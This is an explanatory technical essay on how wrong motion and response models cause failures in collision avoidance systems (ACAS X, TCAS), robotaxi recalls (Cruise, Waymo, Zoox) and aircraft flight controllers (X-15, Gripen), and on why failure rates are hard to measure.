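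Later tests replayed radar records of more than 100,000 real encounters that had triggered TCAS alerts. They also used artificial encounters generated by a statistical model of US air traffic. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) says the model used nine months of radar data and preserves the way air traffic control links the paths of two aircraft. The tests sampled many close passes because random samples of ordinary traffic would contain very few.

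Kochenderfer and colleagues reported that ACAS X reduced near-collisions to 4.8 percent of the number expected without a collision avoidance system, compared with 9.0 percent for TCAS. ACAS X also gave 40 percent fewer alerts overall. But the developers had adjusted it over six rounds of tests on the same kinds of encounters, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new ones.

The exception was aircraft approaching parallel runways, where ACAS X gave 10,363 advisories and TCAS gave 7,580. Two such aircraft can fly close together safely because each follows its own approach path. The planner's model left out these paths, so it allowed for random movements towards the other aircraft. The wrong model caused unnecessary alerts rather than collisions, but pilots who get many such alerts may start to ignore them.

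*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) uses reinforcement learning to search for the most likely ways a collision avoidance system can fail. This search can find failures that random sampling would miss, but it can't show how often they occur in real traffic. According to the paper, sensor noise, slow pilot responses and the need to limit alerts make it impossible to eliminate the risk of near-collisions.

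### Pilots who do not respond as expected

In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer built three versions of the planner with different assumptions about the pilot. In the first, the pilot always responds five seconds after an initial advisory and three seconds after a changed one. In the other two, the delay is random with the same averages. For an initial advisory, the chance of responding is one in six at each second, so 16 percent of pilots have still not responded after ten chances. A pilot who has not yet responded to a changed advisory ignores all advisories in one random version and may keep following the old one in the other.

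They tested each version with all three kinds of pilot in half a million encounters generated from the radar-based traffic model. The table gives near-collisions per 100,000 encounters and, in the last column, the share of encounters with an alert, which hardly depended on the pilot.

| Planner | Fixed delay | Random delay, may ignore all advice | Random delay, may follow old advice | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
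| Assumes a fixed delay | 5.8 | 14.0 | 9.3 | 11.5% |
| Assumes pilots may ignore all advice | 5.9 | 7.2 | 6.5 | 12.9% |
| Assumes pilots may follow old advice | 7.3 | 7.9 | 6.7 | 13.0% |
| TCAS | 11.3 | 26.9 | 20.6 | 47.5% |

The planner that assumed a fixed delay had 142 percent more near-collisions with pilots who might ignore all advice than with the pilots it was designed for, an increase of 8.2 per 100,000 encounters. The planner designed for these less predictable pilots had 7.2 near-collisions per 100,000 encounters, so about 1.4 of the additional 8.2 would have remained even with the right pilot model, because such pilots are harder to protect. The other 6.8 were due to the wrong model. The planner with the right model achieved part of this improvement by giving more alerts.

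Allowing for random delays barely worsened performance when the delay was fixed. The difference between 5.8 and 5.9 is well within the sampling error, which averaged 10 percent of each estimate. The aircraft in this test did not move with independent random accelerations, but every version of the planner still had fewer near-collisions than TCAS. This is stronger evidence for the simple motion model than the first head-on test provided. But none of the simulated pilots manoeuvred against the first advisory, so the test did not cover the most dangerous response.

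The planner also checks whether the pilot is responding by comparing the aircraft's measured vertical speed with the speed each possible response would produce. In one example, the estimated probability of a response took ten seconds to reach 95 percent after the pilot began to respond. An encounter may last 40 seconds, so the planner can't rely on detection alone and has to allow for slow responses from the start.

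### Approval and deployment

The US aviation standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS in September 2018, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing*. In Europe, EASA's *Implementation of the regulatory needs in support of the SESAR deployment* (2024) proposed rules to allow the airliner version, ACAS Xa. In January 2026, Wagner told the US National Transportation Safety Board that the Federal Aviation Administration had approved the standards for ACAS Xa (*Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, 2026). The helicopter version was still in development.

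The presentation concerned the collision near Washington in January 2025. The airliner's TCAS gave its pilots a traffic warning about 20 seconds before impact. In a simulation of the accident, ACAS Xa gave that warning eight seconds earlier. But neither system tells pilots to climb or descend when a descending aircraft is below 900 ft, a limit that TCAS's designers introduced to reduce nuisance alerts. Lowering the limit to 300 ft for ACAS Xa cut the risk of a near-collision by more than 90 percent in simulation. A better dynamics model can't provide this benefit while the limit remains at 900 ft.

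AIN (2026) reported in June that the NTSB wanted ACAS X on aircraft that must now carry TCAS, and that operators might be legally required to install it. Two competing bills in Congress differed on the details. The NTSB objected that one proposal required only a study of whether lowering the altitude limits was feasible. Walsh (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* that House and Senate negotiators had agreed by November on requirements for ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions broadcast by nearby aircraft. ACAS X can use these positions, but requiring only the receiver would not replace TCAS.

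### Different time to learn, different evidence

Both systems correct their predictions several times in the time an action takes to work. An insulin pump receives about 12 glucose readings before half of a dose has acted, and ACAS X updates its estimate about five times before a typical pilot responds. Both also restrict the planner's actions. A pump has a maximum dose, and the early ACAS X could advise a climb or descent at 1,500 or 2,500 ft/min. In both cases the designers penalized the dangerous outcome much more heavily than an unnecessary precaution.

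An insulin planner doses the same person for months, so it can learn that person's sensitivity from small errors. ACAS X may meet an intruder only once and has less than a minute to act, so its designers have to account for variation between pilots beforehand. A pump can stop delivering insulin when its predictions seem unreliable, although insulin already in the body keeps working. ACAS X has no equivalent fallback, because giving no advice is dangerous if the aircraft are about to collide.

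Insulin dosing and collision avoidance rely on different kinds of evidence because near-collisions are rare. A trial using glucose sensors can detect a difference between treatments in 36 people within weeks. If the near-collision rates for ACAS X and TCAS were 5.8 and 11.3 per 100,000 encounters, as in the fixed-delay test, a trial would need about 440,000 encounters with each system for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. It is practical to simulate that many encounters, but whether the result holds for real flights depends on how closely the simulated traffic and pilots resemble real ones.

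## Accident and recall reports

Accident investigations and recall filings describe failures in service, which simulated traffic and pilots may not reproduce.

In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles reports it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Between 2023 and 2025, three robotaxi companies filed recalls that they attributed to wrong predictions of how another vehicle would move. Each company had already replaced the faulty software before filing. The filings don't specify whether the prediction models were linear or deterministic, so they are evidence about wrong models in general.

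### A bus with a hidden front half

On 23 March 2023 in San Francisco, a driverless car operated by Cruise ran into the back of an articulated city bus, which had two sections joined by a flexible coupling. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car detected both sections as the bus pulled out of a stop. As the bus moved into the car's lane, the rear section hid the front one. The bus then slowed down, but the software treated the hidden front section as still moving forward and predicted that the rear section would follow it. The car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph (16 km/h), according to The Robot Report.

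The predicted motion of the front section was in effect a rollout with no measurement to correct it. If the bus was travelling at 8 m/s and braked at 2 m/s², a prediction of constant speed would be wrong by 1 m after one second, 4 m after two and 9 m after three. The car could still detect the rear section, so each new plan could start from that section's true position. But replanning does not help if every new prediction still assumes that the rear section will follow a front section that keeps moving.

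The error could occur only if the car first detected both sections of the bus, the rear section then hid the front one completely, and the bus slowed down close to the car within a few seconds. Nothing in the filing suggests that the bus driver did anything unusual, and Cruise names no other cause. A software release on 12 January had introduced the fault. Cruise updated all 300 affected vehicles on 25 March, two days after the collision, and reported that the same situation would not cause the error again.

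### A pickup truck under tow

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, recalled 444 vehicles after two of its cars hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards. The wheels at the pickup's trailing end were turned, so it travelled at a constant angle to the tow truck and off to one side of it. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) says that the software may have incorrectly predicted the pickup's motion in this configuration. The first car approached from behind, in a lane that the pickup partly blocked, and struck it with its front left corner.

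Waymo doesn't say what motion the software predicted. It may have predicted that the pickup would travel in the direction its body pointed, as vehicles normally do. If the body were at 20 degrees to the road and the pickup moved at 10 m/s, this prediction would put the pickup 3.4 m to the side after one second, about the width of a lane. The software could then plan for a clear lane while the pickup was still blocking it. Waymo (2024) blames a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't confirm it.

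The tow truck contributed to the collision by driving straight ahead in a turn-only lane, which left the pickup sticking out into the next lane. The tow truck driver did not stop after the first contact, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the pickup in the same way. Both cars used the same kind of software, so the two collisions were not independent. A fleet that shares one model can repeat a mistake wherever the same situation occurs, until someone changes the model or takes the cars off the road.

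Neither car had passengers, and nobody was hurt. Waymo began installing corrected software on 20 December and finished on 12 January, but its filing does not describe the correction.

### A car that stopped instead of pulling out

The later case resembles the problems in which a planner relies on one outcome when two are possible. On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi was driving in Las Vegas when a car approached its lane from the side. Claims Journal (2025) reports that the robotaxi predicted the car would keep going, so it slowed and steered right. The car stopped to give way, and the two collided. No one was injured.

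Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) attributes the collision to an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would enter the lane. The error could occur when a vehicle crept forward from a driveway and then stopped. A driver who creeps forward may go or wait, and a planner that gave enough weight to both possibilities would look for an action that is safe either way, such as braking early in its own lane. Steering towards the space the car is expected to leave is safe only if the car leaves it. Villaflor and colleagues' planner avoided this kind of failure in simulation by judging each action by its worst predicted response.

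Zoox found in simulation that the problem occurred only above 40 mph. Zoox doesn't explain why, but a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25 m to stop from 45 mph and only 11 m from 30 mph, so at the lower speed it has more room to correct its plan after the other driver stops.

Zoox paused all driverless operations after the crash. Two days later it restarted them, but only in areas where the maximum speed was below 40 mph. The vehicles were still using the wrong model, in conditions where the error appeared harmless. By 17 April all 270 vehicles had new software, and Zoox lifted the restriction.

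### The X-15's adaptive controller

Two older aviation accidents involved flight controllers, which use the pilot's commands and the aircraft's measured motion to calculate how far to move the control surfaces. Unlike planners, these controllers did not predict the results of several possible actions and choose among them. But their designs also depended on assumptions about how the aircraft would respond, and these assumptions could be wrong.

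The third X-15, an American rocket plane, had an adaptive controller that changed its own gain during flight. The gain determined how strongly the control surfaces reacted to unwanted motion, and the designers wanted it as high as possible throughout the flight. A high gain works well in thin air, where control surfaces have little effect, but it makes the controller overcorrect in denser air.

*The X-15 3-65 Accident*, a NASA study, reports that the aircraft went out of control on 15 November 1967 at 230,000 ft (70 km) and nearly Mach 5. It later broke up, and its pilot, Michael Adams, died. During the descent, the aircraft had reached a position from which Adams could in theory have rolled it upright and pulled out of the dive. But the controller, whose gain was too high, drove the aircraft into increasingly violent pitching.

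The aircraft was descending at about 800 m per second. Air density roughly doubles with every 5 km of descent, so it doubled about every six seconds. If the aircraft's speed stayed the same, the force from a given movement of the control surfaces would double too. For comparison, the best fixed gain for the one-state system tolerates an actuator up to 2.77 times as strong as in the model. The force would reach that limit in about nine seconds, so an adaptive controller would have to lower its gain quickly.

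The accident began with an electrical fault in an onboard experiment, not with the controller, according to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*. The fault disturbed the guidance and control equipment. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* adds that technical problems had increased the pilot's workload and that he probably had vertigo, which would explain why he didn't notice the aircraft drifting off its heading. The accident board recommended a heading display for the ground control room and medical tests for sensitivity to vertigo, neither of which would correct a wrong controller gain.

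In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky later reproduced the aircraft's abnormal behaviour using a nonlinear model of its flight and a detailed model of the original controller. They then designed an adaptive controller with a proof of stability. Their simulation supports the view that the original controller contributed to the accident, but it can't establish how much the pilot's disorientation mattered. NASA did not abandon adaptive control after the accident, and it has reused concepts from the X-15 in a controller for its Space Launch System rocket.

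### The Gripen's control surfaces

Saab's Gripen, a Swedish fighter, is aerodynamically unstable, so a computer must constantly correct its flight to keep it under control. The first prototype crashed while landing in February 1989, and a production aircraft crashed during a display over Stockholm on 8 August 1993. *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), from Sweden's accident investigation board (SHK), attributes both crashes to shortcomings in the control system.

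According to SHK, the pilot in the second crash was coming out of a slow left turn at about 300 km/h. He briefly moved the stick fully to the right to level the wings, then moved it the other way once the aircraft had rolled about 20 degrees. The aircraft nevertheless rolled about 20 degrees past level. When he corrected this, the nose rose unexpectedly. He pushed the stick forward, and the aircraft began to swing in both roll and pitch. After two swings it pitched up steeply at low speed, and he ejected.

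The pilot was unhurt, but about 15 people reported injuries. One woman spent about three weeks in hospital with burns.

Aircraft control surfaces have a maximum turning speed, which a linear model leaves out. When a real surface can't keep up with a command, it is still moving one way after the command has reversed. FlightGlobal reports that extreme stick movements, combined with the limited speed of the control surfaces, delayed the Gripen's response and led to the oscillations.

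The delay appears suddenly. As an invented example, suppose a surface can turn at no more than 60 degrees per second and is commanded to swing back and forth once a second.

| Commanded swing to each side | Speed needed | Actual swing | Delay | Delay as part of a 360-degree cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5° | 28°/s | 4.5° | 0 | 0° |
| 9° | 57°/s | 9° | 0 | 0° |
| 18° | 113°/s | 15° | 0.09 s | 34° |
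| 27° | 170°/s | 15° | 0.16 s | 56° |

In this example, the linear model is exact for commands up to 9 degrees. Tests in that range would show no error, even if the command were doubled from 4.5 to 9 degrees, so they would not reveal what happens at 18 degrees. *A Brief Study of Conditionally Enabled Phase Compensated Rate Limiters*, a 2008 paper on large aircraft, describes the start of such oscillations as "cliff-like".

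Rundqwist, Stahl-Gunnarsson and Enhagen (1997), in *Rate limiters with phase compensation in JAS 39 Gripen*, explain that the delay is dangerous because the control system of an unstable fighter typically has a phase margin of 45 degrees, which means it can tolerate an extra delay of an eighth of a cycle before it becomes unstable. In the example, a swing of 27 degrees would exceed this margin if the margin applied at one cycle per second. This comparison is rough because the reduced swing also changes the stability of the loop. The pilot can lengthen the delay by moving the stick further when the aircraft seems slow to respond, because a larger command takes longer to carry out.

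Saab's engineers knew that the control surfaces had a maximum speed, and the software already limited commands to keep the hydraulic actuators from reaching their own limit. But this software limit also caused a delay. Saab's later P11 software added 11 filters for pitch, roll and yaw. FlightGlobal reports that these filters restrict the effect of stick movements as the surfaces approach their maximum speed, and remove the delay when the pilot rapidly reverses a command. The filters don't raise the maximum speed, but they let the surfaces change direction in time.

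Other causes contributed to both crashes. The wind was very gusty in 1989. In 1993 the aircraft was flying low, and SHK also examined the pilot's violations of limits on load and on angle of attack, the angle between the aircraft's long axis and the oncoming air. In the online discussion *Re: Sweden Fighter Crash*, Willett (1993) quotes an Associated Press report saying that the inquiry cleared the pilot of blame, and that the manufacturer and military officials already knew vigorous stick movements could make the aircraft go out of control. If so, the error in the linear description was known, but the measures against it were inadequate.

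The Swedish Air Force magazine FV-nytt (1994) reported that a parliamentary commission had criticised the government for not informing parliament more clearly of the control problems in the years before the first crash.

### What carries over to planners

A planner with a linear model can make the same error as the Gripen's controller if the model leaves out an actuator's maximum speed. It may plan quick reversals that the machine can't carry out, and replanning can add to the oscillation if each new plan assumes an immediate response. In MPC, engineers can address this directly by limiting the change between successive actions. If a surface turns at no more than 60 degrees per second and the planner acts every 0.02 seconds, the limit is 1.2 degrees per step. The planner also needs the surface's current position, since the last command may not have taken full effect.

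The X-15 accident is relevant to adaptive planners because a learned parameter can go out of date within seconds during a fast descent. Updating parameters can also add to the danger when the system does not change, as in Rohrs' counterexample.

Neither accident is evidence about planner overfitting, because the aircraft's controllers did not search over predicted futures. The recalls provide more direct evidence about planning, especially the Zoox filing, which says that the vehicle may plan its path from the wrong prediction. But the filing doesn't show whether the planner searched for a path that exploited the error or accepted the first reasonable one.

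### Missing denominators

In the Cruise collision, an error about a hidden object delayed braking until a crash was unavoidable. An actuator limit missing from the model contributed to the Stockholm crash, even though a test pilot was at the controls.

None of the reports gives a failure rate. Cruise's faulty software ran on up to 300 vehicles for ten weeks before the collision. The filing doesn't give the number of times a bus met all three conditions in that period, so the collision rate for such encounters could be one in ten or one in 1,000. Waymo calls its towing configuration exceptionally rare but gives no count. All three filings put the share of vehicles with the defect at 100 percent, which means only that every recalled vehicle had the software.

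*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* describes the crash as the only aerospace flight accident to kill a crew member on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. This doesn't show whether adaptation made flying more or less dangerous. That would require knowing how many flights such vehicles made and comparing them with similar flights under fixed controllers.

Independent experts also can't always check the explanation. The companies investigated their own software and wrote the recall filings, and SHK's technical report on the Gripen was secret, with only five copies. A company's statement that it has fixed a fault doesn't prove that the fix works, either. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported in November 2026 that NHTSA was investigating whether an earlier Waymo update had failed to stop its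 cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. That recall did not concern a wrong motion prediction, but any software fix can be doubted in the same way until the vehicles have met the situation again.

A robotaxi that mispredicts a bus's motion from 50 m away can correct its plan in time, and that trip won't appear in a recall filing. According to SHK, the Gripen pilot had flown about 50 displays in the aircraft, including those at the 1992 Farnborough air show. The control system had evidently been adequate for many demanding flights, but we can't tell from the number of displays how many included stick movements as abrupt as the ones over Stockholm.
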